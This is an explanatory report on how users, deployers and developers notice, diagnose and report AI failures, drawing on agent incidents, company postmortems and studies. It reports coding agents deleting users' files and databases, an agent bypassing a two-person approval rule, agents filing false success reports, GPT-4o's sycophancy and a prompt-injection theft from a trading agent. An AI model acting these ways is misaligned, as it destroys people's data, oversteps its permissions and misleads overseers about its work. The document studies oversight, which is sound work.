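# Failure explanations for end users and for developers as two channels of AI oversight

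## Failures, explanations and the people who receive them

Someone has to find an AI system's mistakes before anyone can correct them, and both users and developers are well placed to do so. Users see what the system did to their files, their loan application or their patient, while developers see test results, internal records and statistics from many users. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable, has produced tools for both groups. How well people can oversee AI depends partly on whether these tools help them recognise a failure, work out its cause and get someone to repair it.

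### One deletion from several positions

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of models that also runs its coding agent, Codex. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands and editing files. The next day, Codex deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory during a cleanup task, according to *Incident 1671* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms. Part of the agent reportedly misread $HOME, the setting that holds the address of a user's personal folder, and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process after it had deleted much of his data.

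Shumer knew what he had asked for and what he had lost, but some users know less. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a student described asking an earlier Codex model to delete unneeded files from one project folder. The model began erasing the whole drive, which the student realised only when error messages about other files appeared. The student lost about 700 gigabytes of data.

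The developer had different evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, contains results from replaying the company's own past coding sessions with the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and having a monitoring model grade what it did. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than its predecessor, though the absolute rate stayed low. In one internal case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others and ran the cleanup on those. The day before Shumer lost his files, OpenAI therefore already knew that this kind of failure occurred and had become more frequent, but it knew nothing about his folder.

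After users complained in public, the company looked into what their cases had in common. Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, found that the deletions mostly happened when users had turned on full access and ran the agent without a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model then tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake. A user who had lost one folder could hardly have discovered which settings the cases shared.

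Shumer had set up the agent himself, and the incident database lists him as both a deployer and a victim. In a case from April 2026, the harm also reached businesses that had not deployed the agent. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent erased the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS knew what the agent had access to and what it had been doing at the time, but could not change the model or Cursor. The rental businesses, which had never dealt with the agent, had a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

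A deletion is easy to see once somebody looks for the file, but other failures come with a message that the work succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and the routine turned out to discard every database instruction because each one began with a comment. Of 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues checked against the agents' own records, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Someone who hands over a long task often has no other account of what happened.

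### Terms

A *failure* is an output or action by an AI system that is wrong, harmful or not what someone asked for. The last part matters because a system can do well on its developer's tests and still fail the person using it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected such cases from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, including agents that exceeded their authority, misdescribed their own actions, or used up a customer's time and money without making progress. Developers will miss some of these failures if they count only unfinished tasks, and users will miss others if all they see is the finished task.

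A *flaw* is a lasting property of a system that causes failures. In Shumer's case, the failure was the loss of his files, and the flaw was whatever made the model redefine $HOME and then delete the wrong folder, together with the lack of a safeguard that would have prevented the deletion. Restoring the files from a backup would have repaired the damage but not the flaw, so the same failure could have happened to another user.

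An *end user* is a person who uses an AI system's output or is directly subject to its decisions. A *deployer* is an organisation that runs a system built by someone else, such as a hospital, a bank or PocketOS. A *developer* is an organisation that builds the model or the system around it and can change it. This last term can be confusing with coding agents, because a programmer who uses Codex is a software developer by trade but an end user of Codex. A system can also have several developers. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model and another company made Cursor, so even a well-written complaint could have gone to the wrong company.

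A *failure explanation* is information given to a person to show that a system failed, how it failed, or why. Most explanations of AI decisions instead take the decision as given and describe its grounds. For example, a bank may tell an applicant that low income weighed most heavily against a loan. That explanation would read much the same if the bank's model had used the wrong person's income. A failure explanation would have to point out the mix-up. For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people who build or use language models. Of them, 47% brought up the system's reasons for an output, but only 9% brought up tracing errors and outputs.

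General documentation does not explain individual failures. The GPT-5.6 system card contained a warning that the model could go beyond what users intended, and OpenAI advised people to supervise it on long tasks. A careful reader might have kept the sandbox on, but Shumer could not have learned from the card that his files were disappearing, or why.

An agent's failure often lies more in its sequence of steps than in any single output. *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts two patterns. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the agent's understanding of the situation drifted from the facts over many reasonable-looking steps, until it took an action that could not be undone. On a set of web-research tasks, one wrong choice of tool was usually enough to cause failure. A list of which words in the request influenced the final answer would reveal neither pattern. Finding them requires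 the *trace*, the recorded sequence of the system's inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls and outputs.

An agent can also explain its own failure in writing, as the PocketOS agent did when the company's founder asked what had happened. Such accounts need checking. Of 339 problematic claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 25 presented a cause as established when the evidence did not single it out. In one, an agent blamed a particular audio component when a program produced no sound, although nothing it had observed pointed to that component over the others in the chain.

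### From noticing to fixing

An *oversight channel* is a route by which people get from a failure to a repair. It has five steps:

1. **Notice:** someone recognises that something has gone wrong.
2. **Diagnose:** someone works out what failed and where.
3. **Report:** the information reaches a person or organisation that can act on it.
4. **Triage:** the recipient sorts incoming reports by validity, cause and urgency.
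5. **Fix:** the developer or deployer removes the flaw or blocks its effects.

The order can vary. In the Codex case, users wrote *symptom reports*, which describe what went wrong without evidence of the system's internal state. OpenAI did most of the diagnosis afterwards. Techzine reported that the company planned to change the model's instructions, steer users towards safer permission settings and add further safeguards. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI had patched the fault by 20 August. All five steps worked within about six weeks, but this was a dramatic failure whose first known victim had a large audience.

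Noticing a failure and diagnosing it are easy to confuse, because people who study a failure already know that it happened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) points out that most research on locating an agent's errors starts from runs already known to have failed, and studies the earlier step of noticing the failure. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed. The figure was 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

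If a repair requires all five steps, the probability that a failure leads to one is a product:

P(repair) = P(notice) × P(diagnose) × P(report) × P(triage) × P(fix)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, so the formula holds even if the steps influence one another, for instance because a good diagnosis makes triage easier. A hypothetical channel in which every step works 80% of the time repairs only 33% of failures (0.8⁵). If people instead notice 10% of failures and the other four steps each work 95% of the time, the channel repairs about 8%. Perfecting those four steps would raise the repair rate only to 10%, while doubling the share of failures that people notice would raise it to 16%. A channel therefore gains little from an excellent diagnosis tool if nobody notices the failures, or from an excellent warning if nobody reads the complaints.

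A developer can find a flaw without hearing about every failure it causes. If a flaw causes *n* failures, and each has an independent chance *q* of leading to a usable report, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in a thousand and 5,000 failures, that chance is more than 99%. A large number of users can therefore make up for a low rate of reporting, provided the reports survive triage, but not for failures that look like success to everyone, since *q* is then close to zero for all users. It also helps little with a rare failure that does great harm the first time.

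### Explainable to whom?

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, trace the idea that different people need different explanations to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine and geology. Their builders wanted explanations both for testing and to win the trust of end users. Because the programs worked with symbols, they could print a trace of their reasoning. Developers often found these traces hard to follow, and doctors or engineers did not recognise the reasoning at all. Neural networks do not produce even this kind of trace, because the activity of artificial neurons does not read as a chain of reasons.

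Agents have partly brought back readable records of failure, since people can read their logs of commands and messages, though the logs are long. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) presents a system that turns these logs into an illustrated report for both technical and non-technical readers, and a structured data file for monitoring software. The old difficulty of serving both audiences from one record has also returned.

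Preece and colleagues divide the people who ask for explanations into four communities. Developers want to test and debug. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, among whom the paper counts lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, want fairness and accountability. Users want to know whether to act on an output and how to justify doing so. For an insurer's AI tool, users include the employee who operates it, the company's director and the client, so this group covers both what this report calls end users and what it calls deployers.

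The paper connects these groups with a distinction from software engineering between *verification*, which means checking that a system was built right, and *validation*, which means checking that it is the right system. Developers and theorists lean towards verification and explanations that draw on a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists lean towards validation and explanations constructed after the fact, such as comparisons with similar cases. Preece and colleagues admit that this may overgeneralise, and they have no survey to support it. They also doubt that each group needs a separate explanation, and propose a layered one instead. For a system that labels wildlife photographs, the bottom layer would show which parts of an image led to the label "gorilla". The next would show that these parts are features of a gorilla, and the top layer would give evidence that the system does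 not put that label on pictures of humans.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, considered most such schemes speculative, so they interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. They used the interviews to write the Stakeholder Playbook, a guide to what people in different roles want explained. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Many preferred to try the system on unusual cases or ask an engineer they trusted. Because nearly all had held more than one role, Hoffman and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of roles instead of fixed groups.

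The finding about failure is the most useful part of the Playbook for oversight, but it comes from a narrow sample. All 18 participants were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees, and 16 were men. One recalled sitting down next to a system's developer to ask basic questions, but added that this was often unrealistic. It is even less realistic for a patient or a loan applicant. Deployers can struggle too, and several whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed said they could not ask for the relevant information because they did not know what harms an AI system might cause.

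These studies record what people want to be told. They leave open which failures an end user, a deployer or a developer can notice, and whether explanations make them better at noticing failures or only more confident. They also leave open who gains or loses by reporting a failure, whom the law obliges to report it, and whether reports lead to fixes. Software companies have handled bug reports and regulators have overseen product recalls for decades, so their records can be used to test the answers. A second channel adds little to the first if users and developers miss the same failures.

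## Which failures users, deployers and developers can each notice

Different failures take different evidence to notice. If a chatbot names the wrong capital city, anyone who knows the right one can spot the mistake in a single answer. But when a bank rejects a woman's loan application, neither she nor the employee who handled it can tell from that decision whether the bank's credit model treats women worse than men. Someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to find out.

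### The evidence that each group has

Failures fall into six overlapping groups according to the evidence that a person needs to notice them:

| Evidence needed | Example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Thai characters in the middle of an English reply | End users, as soon as they read it |
| Knowledge of the right answer | A letter citing a law that does not exist | End users and deployers' staff who know the subject; developers, for test questions with known answers |
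| Local context | An image caption that calls a mosque a church | End users and deployers who know the place or community |
| Comparison across many cases | A credit model that approves one group less often | Deployers, for their own cases; developers, if they receive the data |
| Later outcomes | A scan marked healthy for a patient who turns out to be ill | Deployers that follow up; patients, for their own case |
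| Internal state and logs | Requests sent to the wrong type of server | Developers; deployers and users, for whatever runs on their own machines |

End users are best at noticing failures that are visible in the output and concern a subject they know. A lawyer may recognise immediately that a cited ruling does not exist, while a client who asks the same question may never think to look it up. Developers can test a system on thousands of questions with known answers, compare its versions and search their own server logs. But they often do not know what a user wanted, whether the user acted on the answer, or what happened as a result.

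Deployers such as hospitals have evidence that both patients and developers lack. A hospital's staff see a diagnostic tool's output for every patient, know how the local scanners and records work, and later learn many of the patients' actual diagnoses. However, they see only their own hospital's cases and cannot inspect the model. Deployers' knowledge of outcomes also has gaps. A bank finds out when a borrower its model approved fails to repay, but it doesn't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank will therefore notice much more easily when its model is too generous than when it is too strict.

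A deployer's size also affects which failures it can notice. A large bank can compare its decisions on different groups of applicants, but PocketOS had one live database and learned what its coding agent could do only when it lost that database.

### Failures that pass without a complaint

Even when a user could notice a failure from a single output and some knowledge of the subject, they may not react to it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats with ChatGPT. The users had received free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details. The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the service ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sample includes only English conversations and leaves out immediate refusals,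 explicit material and attempts to trick the model.

To label the conversations, AI models first tagged each turn with signals, such as the chatbot contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then used only a summary of these signals to label whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, its labels matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 94% of the time, compared with 86% when both models worked from the conversations themselves. The labels are therefore consistent but not necessarily correct, because both models used the same summary and an error in it could affect both.

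Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 79% of these the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% it was visible, meaning the user corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request. The remaining 9% were mixed, because the user objected to one problem but not another. A developer who searched only for complaints and corrections would find a problem in about a fifth of the conversations with failures.

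Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns. Three of these were each more common than visible failures. In the *walkaway*, the most frequent, the user stops writing with the request unmet. In the *silent mismatch*, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask. In the *confidence trap*, it presents false information with certainty, often with invented details, and the user accepts it. Other conversations drifted off topic, went round in circles, contained contradictions the chatbot did not acknowledge, or only partly recovered. Ten conversations fitted no pattern.

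The walkaway shows that users sometimes notice invisible failures. A user who sees at once that an answer is useless and closes the window looks the same in the data as a user who believed it. The 79% figure therefore measures what developers cannot learn from users' replies better than it measures what users fail to notice.

Conversation length also affects the figure. In 63% of chats (coincidentally also the share that contained a failure), the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. In longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50% of failures, which is still a large share but suggests that much of the silence in the full sample came from people who asked one question and left.

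The chatbots in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message chats and had four newer models answer the same requests: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed, because no user read the new answers and could object to them. The re-run is good evidence that failures have become rarer, though some of the answers Opus graded were its own. It provides little evidence about how often today's users react to failures. Developers have also released stronger models since the test.

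Both authors work at Bigspin AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring, and Potts is also at Stanford University. They have published their data and code, so others can check the labels. They found that visible failures were most over-represented in software development, which is one of their less surprising results and probably one of the more reliable. Programmers can run the code they receive, and an error message gives them evidence that someone asking for a poem or a historical fact does not get.

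People's expectations may also affect what they notice. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, most of which put the participant in the role of its user. The scenarios covered 12 types of failure, and eight specialists checked that each one illustrated the intended type. Half of the scenarios described only what the person was using the chatbot for, and participants said what could go wrong. The other half also described the failure, and participants judged how likely it was.

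When participants had to think of a failure themselves, they mentioned poor output in 27.8% of their answers and invented information in 26.7%. They rarely mentioned malicious use, developers' misuse of data, or a lack of openness about what a system can and cannot do. In one scenario, Waso answers a student's question about current events with long passages from a paywalled article. The student got what they wanted and has little reason to see a failure, though the newspaper might see one.

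Experience with AI did not remove this gap. Of the participants, 93% used generative AI, and more than half of these users called themselves proficient. Yet non-users mentioned problems with data collection more often. The high share of users also makes the sample unrepresentative of the American public. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that asking people to imagine being the user may have discouraged them from thinking of malicious use. The survey also measured which failures came to mind, and people may recognise a failure in practice that they would not have thought of in advance.

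### Local knowledge and pooled evidence

Users nevertheless find failures that specialists have missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) is named for the process in which people detect and investigate an algorithm's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. It describes a product team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, but learned only after release that the system labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious buildings as churches. Anyone who worshipped in one of those buildings could have noticed the mistake from a single caption.

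Shen and colleagues give several reasons why the best-equipped testers miss such failures. Testers may not share the background of the people affected, and so do not know where to look. Some failures appear only when people use a system in ways its developer did not expect. Hiring many testers does not solve either problem if they carry out set tasks outside their normal lives and do not resemble the system's users.

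The best-known case began in September 2020, when the doctoral student Colin Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. The site's algorithm for cropping large pictures kept showing Madland in the preview, even after he changed the order of the faces. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that other users then devised. They put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of one picture, with a wide blank space between them, so that the preview could show only one of them. The algorithm seemed to favour McConnell whichever of them was on top. Twitter, which had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, stopped cropping pictures this way in May 2021.

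Madland's first picture could have been a coincidence. Users repeated the test with other faces and layouts, and together gathered evidence from many cases that no individual user had. Small business owners on Yelp likewise worked together to investigate whether its review filter disadvantaged businesses that did not advertise there. Booking.com users examined its ratings together after noticing that the scores did not match their expectations.

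Two users can sometimes spot a possible failure by comparing their results. Some married couples found that Apple Card had given the husband a much higher credit limit than the wife. Spouses often share their finances, so a large difference between them is more suspicious than the same difference between strangers. However, couples with equal limits had no reason to post about them, so the complaints could not show how common the difference was. New York's financial regulator investigated the card and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

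Li, Kingsley and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets from four such investigations, including those into Twitter's cropping and Apple Card. Some users proposed explanations or gathered evidence, while others put the findings in a wider social context. Many mainly passed the news on or expressed anger, which the researchers concluded was especially important for getting companies and authorities to respond. At least three of the four investigations led to some kind of change.

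That success rate probably does not apply to users' investigations in general, because the researchers chose cases that had already attracted many participants. Several of the people who started the investigations that Shen and colleagues list were also researchers or programmers, who are more likely than most people to suspect a pattern behind one odd result. The cases show that users can find failures that need local knowledge, and that a group of users can find some that need comparison, but not how many such failures users miss.

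### Rare failures and unequal rates

Some failures are so rare that testing will probably miss them, yet a popular system will produce them many times. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million uses, and the developer runs 100,000 independent tests before release. The chance that at least one test produces the failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The developer will therefore most likely release the system without having seen the failure. After a billion uses, the failure will have occurred about 1,000 times. If users react to 12% of these failures, as in Potts and Sudhof's sample, and report 1% of the ones they react to (an assumed figure), the expected number of reports is 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.01 = 1.2, and there is a 30% chance of no reports.

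More testing would help, but the developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. That may be practical for short answers that software can grade, but not for agent runs that take hours. The developer could instead have software scan the logs of all billion uses. If it detected 10% of the failures, it would find about 100. If it also wrongly flagged one normal use in 10,000, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Someone would have to find the 100 real cases among them, so a developer can have a record of every failure and still not notice one.

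Other failures are common but look normal one at a time. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. Out of every 100 applicants from the second group, ten miss out on a loan because of the difference, but none of the 50 rejected applicants can tell whether they are among the ten. A standard formula gives the number of cases per group, *n*, that someone needs to detect a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

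n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With approval rates of 60% and 50%, *n* is about 385 per group. If the second group's rate were 55%, *n* would rise to roughly 1,500 per group, because smaller differences are harder to tell from chance.

A bank can easily collect that many decisions, but it also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. A small lender may need years to collect enough. The company that built the model might combine data from many lenders, but only if they share it. The groups may also differ in income or debts, so a gap in approvals is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a failure.

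Both calculations concern a failure that someone has already thought of, but developers also need to know how likely they are to see a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 1953 statistical method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. By the same reasoning, if 1,000 test sessions produce 50 kinds of failure that each occur only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 5%.

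This estimate goes up and down as results come in, so a developer who checks it after every test and stops at the first encouraging figure will tend to stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues devised an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had identified failures in these sessions, which the researchers then grouped into 538 categories. The chance that the next session would show a new category began at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. At 95% confidence, their method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to confirm that it had fallen below 10%.

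Even this result covers only failures that an AI judge recognised. Sessions that an earlier judge had rated successful counted as free of failures, so the count could have missed an agent's convincing but false report. The method also gives every new failure the same weight, whether the agent misnames a file or deletes a database. As Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge, no sampling method can bound the expected harm from a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample and whose damage has no upper limit.

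### How OpenAI and Anthropic missed failures

Companies' accounts of their own mistakes show these limits in practice. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

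OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, before release, the model's automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Within two days of completing the release, it concluded from early use, internal signals and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

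Users may enjoy a flattering answer even though it is a failure. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and believes this contributed to the problem because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped the company notice. The expert testers did better by talking to the model at length and comparing it with their idea of a good assistant. OpenAI therefore had useful evidence before release but gave it too little weight.

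In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Anthropic's model Claude, before the company had found a problem. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the early reports were hard to distinguish from the complaints it usually receives. The company opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

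The earliest bug began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other. Companies that used Claude through Google's cloud service would hardly have noticed, because fewer than one request in 200,000 there went to the wrong server.

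The other two bugs interfered with how the model chooses its next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which any user could see was wrong. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next word. Whether this happened depended on unrelated operations, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on. A user could see only a poor answer, which a model without the bug also sometimes produces.

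Anthropic had far more evidence than its users but did not notice the decline sooner. Its tests did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers users complained about. Users' examples helped the company isolate the causes, but finding them required access to its servers and code.

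A similar case followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April, traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March the company reduced the amount of reasoning that the agent did by default, because some users found it slow.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning at every later turn, so that it became forgetful and repetitive.
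- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.

The memory bug got through human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff ran a different version of the product from the public one, and two unrelated changes hid the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it. The instruction to be brief caused no decline in the original tests, but when the company later ran a wider set, one test showed a 3% drop.

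Some users told the company that it had "gaslit" them by failing to admit a problem, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the agent unusable for complex engineering, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic says that it began investigating in early March, and that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible. Programmers may be unusually good at providing such examples. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash would find it harder to show that its advice had become worse.

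In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed that the system had changed because they had used it before. New users would have had nothing to compare it with. The companies' accounts are also a biased sample, because the companies wrote them after public complaints. A failure that neither users nor staff noticed would not have led to a postmortem.

### How longer agent runs change what users can see

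A chatbot's user can usually read each answer before deciding what to do next, but an agent can take hundreds of steps before its user looks again. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in 695 incidents from two public databases. In 453 incidents, the user was involved in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead, and the user only handed over the task, approved proposals or watched. The researchers found the same 12 types of failure in both groups, but in different forms.

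In the more closely supervised cases, users often missed a single action or setting. A woman in Portland, for example, did not realise that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees until the employee told them. When agents worked more independently, users missed a whole series of actions. One person asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop but could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user could have spotted the mistake from one output if the agent had proposed each deletion separately. Because it deleted files in the background, the user had to check a log or discover the loss later.

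Mistakes can also spread before anyone notices them. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a security check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the error reached more than 170 apps. An attacker gave deceptive instructions to another agent, which traded cryptocurrency, and nobody noticed the queued instructions until about $106,200 had left the account.

Users of coding agents can often open a log of the agent's commands, which gives them some of the evidence that once mainly developers had. But people delegate long tasks to save time, and checking every step would take up much of the time saved. Many will read only the agent's final report, which is a poor substitute for the log because Yang and colleagues often found false or unsupported claims in such reports.

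Deployers matter here because they often decide how an agent runs. According to Wang and colleagues, the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. A company that lets an agent work overnight and shows its staff only the result makes some failures harder for them to notice. It could instead show them each consequential step without changing the model.

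Only 38 of the 695 incidents involved users who could not see what the system was doing, had done or was about to do, and those incidents were split evenly between the two levels of independence. Wang and colleagues make clear that these numbers do not measure how common the problem is, because the databases contain only incidents that became public. The databases therefore leave out any agent's mistake that nobody has discovered.

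People who never used the agent have the least information about its failures. Amazon's agent Kiro, which had inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Customers could tell that the service was down, but they had no way of knowing that an AI agent had caused the outage.

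## Explanations for end users and deployers

When an AI agent takes a cloud service offline, customers notice the outage but not its cause. An explanation can help people notice a failure, locate its cause, or support a complaint. A warning that an eye photograph is blurred helps a nurse notice a problem, and a log showing which command deleted a folder helps a programmer locate the cause. A complaint needs a record that other people can check and the name of whoever is responsible. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for the other two.

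Explanation tools long served mainly engineers. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanations internally to check their own models. The staff interviewed found it hard to offer explanations to end users, partly because of privacy risks and partly because good information was difficult to produce in real time. Chatbots and agents now routinely give their users reasons, links and reports, but much of this material is as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one.

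### What users and deployers receive

| Explanation | Failure it could expose | Hard case | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence statement | A guess that looks like knowledge | A wrong answer with high confidence | Noticing |
| Source citation | A claim that its source contradicts | A source that is itself wrong | Noticing, complaining |
| Summary of reasoning | A slip in a calculation | A fluent argument from a false premise | Noticing |
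| Reasons for a decision | Use of irrelevant information | The right factor with the wrong value | Locating, complaining |
| Error message | A step that did not run | A step that ran but did the wrong thing | Noticing, locating |
| Action log | An action that nobody asked for | One harmful step among hundreds | Locating, complaining |
| Instructions and system card | Use outside the tested conditions | A mistake on an ordinary case | Noticing, complaining |

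A system can produce a *confidence statement* in two ways. The model can write down how sure it is, or software can calculate a figure from the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. One such figure is entropy, which for a true-or-false verdict is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of "true". Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and about 0.29 when *p* is 95%. High entropy gives the user a reason to check. Low entropy is weaker evidence, because a model that strongly favours a false answer gets the same figure as one that strongly favours a true answer. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* draws a similar practical lesson: a chatbot may misjudge its own confidence, but if it admits to low confidence, the user should not trust the answer.

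*Source citations* usually come from a search the system runs for the question, though a model can also make them up. They help only people who look at them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on a source 22–28% of the time.

*Reasons for a decision* may be a list of factors, highlighted words or a short text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to produce highlights. One deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's output changes. If deleting "California" from a claim lowers the probability of the model's verdict from 90% to 60%, that word scores 30 points. Other methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, or fit a simple model that imitates the complex one on inputs similar to the one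 being explained. Scores for single words miss some reasons, for example that a name matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence.

Sun distinguishes a *faithful* explanation, which reflects how the model reached its output, from a *plausible* one, which makes sense to the reader. Even a faithful explanation can hide a failure, as when the bank's model used the wrong person's income. Printing the income figure next to the reason would let the applicant spot the mistake.

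A *summary of reasoning* is based on the text that many models write before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this text instead of the original. A company can also give a finished answer to a second model and ask it to write a justification, which need not reflect how the first model arrived at the answer.

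*Error messages* and *action logs* come from ordinary software, which records a failed connection or a deleted file whether or not the model mentions it. Such messages alerted the student whose drive Codex was erasing. But many users see only the agent's account of this evidence.

### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

A model's explanation of its own answer can be fluent even when the answer is wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 language models problems from a graduate economics exam, adding a red herring to some versions. When the models had to explain their answers, the red herring cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49% and the share with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%. The share of coherent explanations fell only from 86% to 85%. A student who judged the answers by the coherence of the explanations would have had almost no sign that the models were doing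 worse.

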